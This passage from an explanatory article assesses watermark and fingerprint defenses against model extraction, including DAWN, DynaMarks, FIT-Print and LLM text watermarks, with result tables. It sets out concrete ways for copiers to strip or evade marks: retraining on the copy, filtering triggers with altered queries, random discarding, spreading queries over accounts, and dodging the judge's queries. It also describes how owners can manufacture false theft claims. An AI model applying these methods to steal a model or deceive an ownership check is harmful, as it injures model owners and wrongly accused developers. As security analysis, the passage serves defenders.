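They also argued that a copier would struggle to tune these methods without correctly labeled test images. With dropout, the digit copy's accuracy jumped between 10% and 50% during training, so the copier would have to know when to stop. But a copier can set aside some of the victim's answers and measure how often the copy agrees with them. Newer attacks also routinely discourage memorising. The self-teaching step in *Black-Box Dissector* made copies much less sensitive to the wrong labels that adaptive misinformation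 returns, and it would probably weaken DAWN's mark too.

The large trigger set makes these weakened marks look like stronger evidence than they would be in practice. DAWN would normally plant 109 triggers in a copy of a ten-class model. If the copy repeated a quarter of them, the chance of an unrelated model doing as well would be about 1 in 140,000.

### Copying the copy

A copier can also remove the mark after training. The copy gives false labels only for the inputs that DAWN chose, so the copier can use it to label fresh inputs that include none of these triggers. The copier then trains a second network on the results or continues training the first copy on them. Szyller and colleagues tried both methods on six copies.

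| Victim | First copy's accuracy | Second copy: accuracy | Second copy: false labels | Further training: accuracy | Further training: false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 71.1% | 49.1% | 11.1% | 63.7% | 22.2% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 50.7% | 29.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 45.7% | 37.8% | 3.0% | 38.4% | 4.1% |
| Traffic signs, large network | 97.7% | 97.3% | 17.6% | 97.2% | 7.8% |
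| CIFAR-10, large network | 88.4% | 84.9% | 11.9% | 84.9% | 16.8% |
| Objects (Caltech256) | 72.0% | 71.0% | 9.7% | 70.8% | 22.6% |

All twelve results fall well below the 50% that DAWN requires. The three small models lost much of their accuracy, but the three large ones lost less than four points.

Pruning, which here meant setting randomly chosen weights to zero, was less effective. Five of the six copies had to lose at least 16 points of accuracy before they repeated fewer than half of the false labels. The exception was the large traffic-sign copy, which repeated 73% of the false labels before pruning. With half its weights set to zero, it repeated only 33% and was still 97.4% accurate. But the copier doesn't know which inputs are triggers, so they cannot tell how much pruning is enough.

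In an independent study, *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested published watermarks for image classifiers against a wide range of removal attacks and concluded that none was robust in practice.

### How short of data copiers are

Szyller and colleagues conceded that DAWN fails against a copier with unlimited natural images, but argued that most copiers have few. The small models in the table did so badly because they were copied from only a few real images.

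The reply is weak against Knockoff Nets. In these experiments, "unlimited" meant two sets of 100,000 photographs from the public ImageNet collection. The attacker sends the second set to its own copy, so it pays no further fees and the victim's owner doesn't see those queries. Anyone who can afford the first extraction of an everyday image classifier can probably afford the second.

The reply is more convincing for specialised models. A classifier of medical scans may give meaningless answers to photographs of furniture, and scans are hard to obtain. Attacks that generate their own images could help here. Their main drawback is needing millions of queries, but querying one's own copy takes only computing time.

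### Finding the false answers

If a copier could identify the false answers before training, it could discard them and the copy would never carry the mark. When DAWN hashes the raw input, the copier can find the false answers by sending slightly altered versions of each input. Suppose a copier sends 100,000 photographs to a CIFAR-10 model and then sends each again with one pixel changed. About 109 photographs get a false answer the first time and about 109 others the second time. The copier discards every photograph whose two answers disagree. On average, only about 0.1 photographs would get a false answer both times, so the remaining training data would carry effectively no mark. At Amazon's old price, the extra queries cost $10.

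DAWN's mapping gives near-identical inputs the same decision, which is meant to stop a copier from finding triggers by querying altered versions of an image. The mapping succeeded on 85% of altered digits, and Szyller and colleagues concluded that 85% of the triggers would stay in the copier's data. But the 85% is a share of queries, and a copier could discard an image if any of ten altered versions got a different answer. Only 20% of the triggers would then survive if the mapping's failures were independent, too few to pass DAWN's test. About 85% would survive if the failures were concentrated on the same few triggers. It is unclear from the published figures which is closer to the truth, and DAWN's main experiments left the mapping out. The copier would lose few other images to this filter, because small changes altered the victim's true label for fewer than 0.3% of all the digits.

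Looking for odd examples after training did not help the copier find DAWN's triggers. One tested method trains a network on all the answers, groups the examples by their activations in the last hidden layer, and treats the smaller group as suspicious. It caught 67 of 250 triggers on average and wrongly discarded 26% of the clean data, which is no better than discarding answers at random. Detectors that search for a planted pattern, such as a yellow square, also fail, because DAWN's triggers are ordinary images with wrong labels.

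A copier can get around DAWN's 50% rule by discarding answers at random. Throwing away 60% of the answers also removes about 60% of the triggers. To end up with 100,000 answers, the copier has to send 250,000 queries, for $25 instead of $10. The copy then repeats about 109 of 272 false labels, or 40%, and is judged innocent. An unrelated ten-class model would repeat only about 27, and the probability of its reaching 109 is below 10^−37. A test based on this probability instead of a fixed share would catch the copy. Szyller and colleagues did not consider the strategy realistic, again because it needs more data.

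Chakraborty and colleagues tested their scheme, DynaMarks, against repeated queries. When the top score is above 0.9, the scheme moves a random amount of probability, between 0.01 and 0.19, to another class. A copier who asked each question 100 times and averaged the answers still reproduced the mark, because averaging removes the variation between answers but not the average shift. To test a suspect model, the owner measures how far its scores are from the original model's and divides that by how far they are from the altered model's. A ratio above 1 counts as a match. The copies made from averaged answers had ratios between 1.80 and 2.56, and three innocent models, one for each dataset, had ratios between 0.19 and 0.58. Three models are too few to show how often the test would wrongly flag an innocent model.

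### How often an innocent model matches

DAWN calculates its tiny probabilities of a false match by assuming that an unrelated ten-class model repeats each false label one time in ten. That rate may be too low for Knockoff Nets. A photograph of furniture has no true label in a bird classifier, and DAWN makes its false answer by shuffling the victim's highest scores. In the *Black-Box Dissector* example, the common yellowthroat scored almost as high as Anna's hummingbird, the victim's top label. DAWN could return "common yellowthroat" as the false label, and an independently trained bird classifier might well give the same answer. The judge checks that the victim's top label differs from the false one, but this does not rule out a match with an independent model.

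If an unrelated ten-class model matched 30% of the false labels instead of 10%, the chance that it would match at least 55 of 109 would rise from about 1.9 × 10^−26 to about one in 160,000. An owner could measure the real match rate by testing the triggers on models known not to be stolen.

### When the copier uses many accounts

Spreading queries over many accounts defeats the monitors but does not remove DAWN's watermark. DAWN gives the same input the same answer whichever account sends it, so the copy learns the same false labels. But the owner registers a separate trigger set for each account, so spreading the queries makes each set small.

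Suppose ten accounts share the 100,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 model. Each account has about 11 triggers, and an unrelated model would match at least six of them about three times in 10,000. If the judge tested the trigger sets of a million customers, about 300 would match by chance, and the ten real matches would be hard to distinguish from these.

Szyller and colleagues proposed raising the rate of false answers in proportion to the number of accounts they wanted to withstand. Withstanding 35 accounts would mean falsifying fewer than 1% of answers for the Caltech256 model, 3.8% for the large CIFAR-10 model and 15% for the digit model. They assumed that a copier would control a few tens of accounts at most, far fewer than the roughly 24,000 in Anthropic's allegations, and recommended phone or credit card checks to keep the number down.

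Combining the accounts' triggers would restore the evidence, but the owner has to choose the accounts on other grounds, such as shared payment details. An owner who picked accounts because their triggers matched could build a case against any model. Combining every customer's triggers doesn't help either. With ten million triggers in total, an unrelated ten-class model would match about a million by chance, give or take a thousand, so the copier's hundred triggers would be too few to notice.

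Even a reliable watermark match shows only that a model learned from answers the API gave to a particular account. If the account holder published those answers as a dataset, someone else may have trained the model on them.

### Getting the suspect to answer

The judge has to query the suspect model, and the model's operator may try to recognise those queries. A copier who kept the inputs used for the extraction could check each incoming query against them and return a different label for any match. This takes 28 to 44 milliseconds per query. The judge can add noise to the triggers so that they no longer match exactly. At a moderate noise level, all six copies in Szyller and colleagues' tests still repeated more than half of the false labels, though three exceeded half by less than five percentage points.

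The copier then has to find the nearest stored image instead of an exact match, which took more than seven seconds per query with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers considered this too slow for a real service, but they compared each query with every stored image. Approximate search, which is common in image retrieval, would probably be much faster.

### False claims of ownership

DAWN's public board prevents an owner from inventing evidence after seeing a rival's model. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a way to prepare false evidence in advance. Two of DAWN's designers, Szyller and N. Asokan, were on the team. A dishonest accuser constructs adversarial examples and submits them as evidence. Because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, independent models are likely to answer them in the way that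 would count as proof of theft.

The researchers described in general terms how ownership tests work, and their attack succeeded against every scheme they tried that fit the description. The attack also produced a false claim against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. They concluded that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples, which remains unsolved.

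DAWN's checks do not seem to rule out a false accusation by a dishonest owner. The board records when an owner registered a trigger set, but not whether any customer sent those inputs. The owner could invent a customer, register pictures of cats altered so that most classifiers call them dogs, and train the victim model to go on calling them cats. A rival's model would then call them dogs, matching the registered labels but not the victim model's answers, and the judge would find theft. The rival could refute the claim only by showing that it had published a hash of its own model before the owner did. An honest developer whose model was newer, or who had never registered one, would lose the dispute.

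Fingerprints have the same weakness. A fingerprint is a set of test inputs on which a model and its copies are expected to behave alike, so the owner does not have to plant anything. *FIT-Print* (2025), which proposes a fingerprint meant to resist false claims, attacked three existing methods and made independent models appear about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer.

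### Marks in the text of language models

Owners of language models plant a statistical pattern in the text their models return, then look for it in what a suspect model writes. They cannot simply falsify one answer in a thousand and later look for the same label, because the copies write free text. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ten defenses, including three that plant such patterns, under matched conditions. The victim returned only text, and the copier made 1,000 queries. In the tests of defenses, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the copies started from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

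The benchmark covers six attacks. SeqKD trains the copy directly on the victim's answers. Model Leeching puts its questions into templates and keeps only the parsed answer. QEDKS starts from a few questions and sends follow-ups. LoRD and SODA also use the copy's own answers, and train it to prefer the victim's. GAD trains a second model to tell the victim's answers from the copy's, and uses that model's output to improve the copy. The researchers tested the defenses mainly against SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA.

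Results depended heavily on the attack. Two of the three query monitors, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch of QEDKS queries but at most one SeqKD batch in 20, because SeqKD's query pool was mostly real user prompts. PRADA, adapted to text, flagged no QEDKS batches and raised a false alarm on one of only four honest batches. Antidistillation sampling, which ADS-C adapted for image classifiers, lowered the QEDKS copy's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8% but slightly raised the SODA copy's.

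The best-known of the three planted patterns, which the benchmark calls Radioactivity, uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary for the victim model to favor. An unmarked model should choose these tokens about 25% of the time, so 300 or more of them in a 1,000-token text would occur by chance about once in 5,000 tries. A second scheme, ADFP, also plants a keyed pattern and calculates the probability that a suspect's text would show it by chance. The table gives these probabilities for copies trained on unmarked and marked answers.

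| Scheme | SeqKD: unmarked, marked | QEDKS: unmarked, marked | SODA: unmarked, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADFP | 1, 1 | 0.92, 0.88 | 1, 1 |
| Radioactivity | 0.36, 0.32 | 0.000000026, 0.000000025 | 0.028, 0.18 |

ADFP found nothing in any copy. Radioactivity did worse, giving strong evidence against a QEDKS copy that had never seen a marked answer. With a 5% probability threshold, it would flag only one of the three copies trained on marked text, but two of the three that had learned from the victim without marked text. The third scheme, GINSEW, plants a faint wave in the token probabilities and measures how far it rises above the noise. Its readings were all around 10^−20, so the differences between them probably mean nothing.

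Another method, DuFFin, plants no watermark and compares a suspect model's answers to 508 multiple-choice questions with the victim's. The three extracted copies agreed with the victim on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, while four models that had not been extracted from it agreed on 28% to 71%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the victim's own family, agreed most often.

Liu and colleagues also tested two ways of removing a pattern by rewriting the marked answers before training. DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, rewords them, and back-translation translates them into French and back into English. The results for Radioactivity with SeqKD are typical. Similarity measures how closely the copy's answers resemble the victim's, and a higher score is better for the copier.

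| Copy trained on | Accuracy | Similarity to victim | Probability of the pattern by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked answers | 58.3% | 0.374 | 0.90 |
| Marked answers | 58.1% | 0.377 | 0.31 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 56.1% | 0.173 | 0.53 |
| Marked, then back-translated | 48.6% | 0.088 | 0.80 |

Rewriting moved the watermark reading back towards that of an unmarked copy, but the mark was never strong enough to prove theft, so the copier had no reason to remove it. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by two points and cut similarity by about half, and back-translation lowered accuracy by more than nine points.

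These copies were trained on only 1,000 answers, and a pattern too faint to detect in them might become clear over the millions of exchanges that Anthropic alleges. But more answers would not fix a test that wrongly puts the odds against an unmarked copy's innocence at about 38 million to one. Before relying on such a test, an owner would have to run it on many unmarked models, including ones trained with the same kinds of questions.
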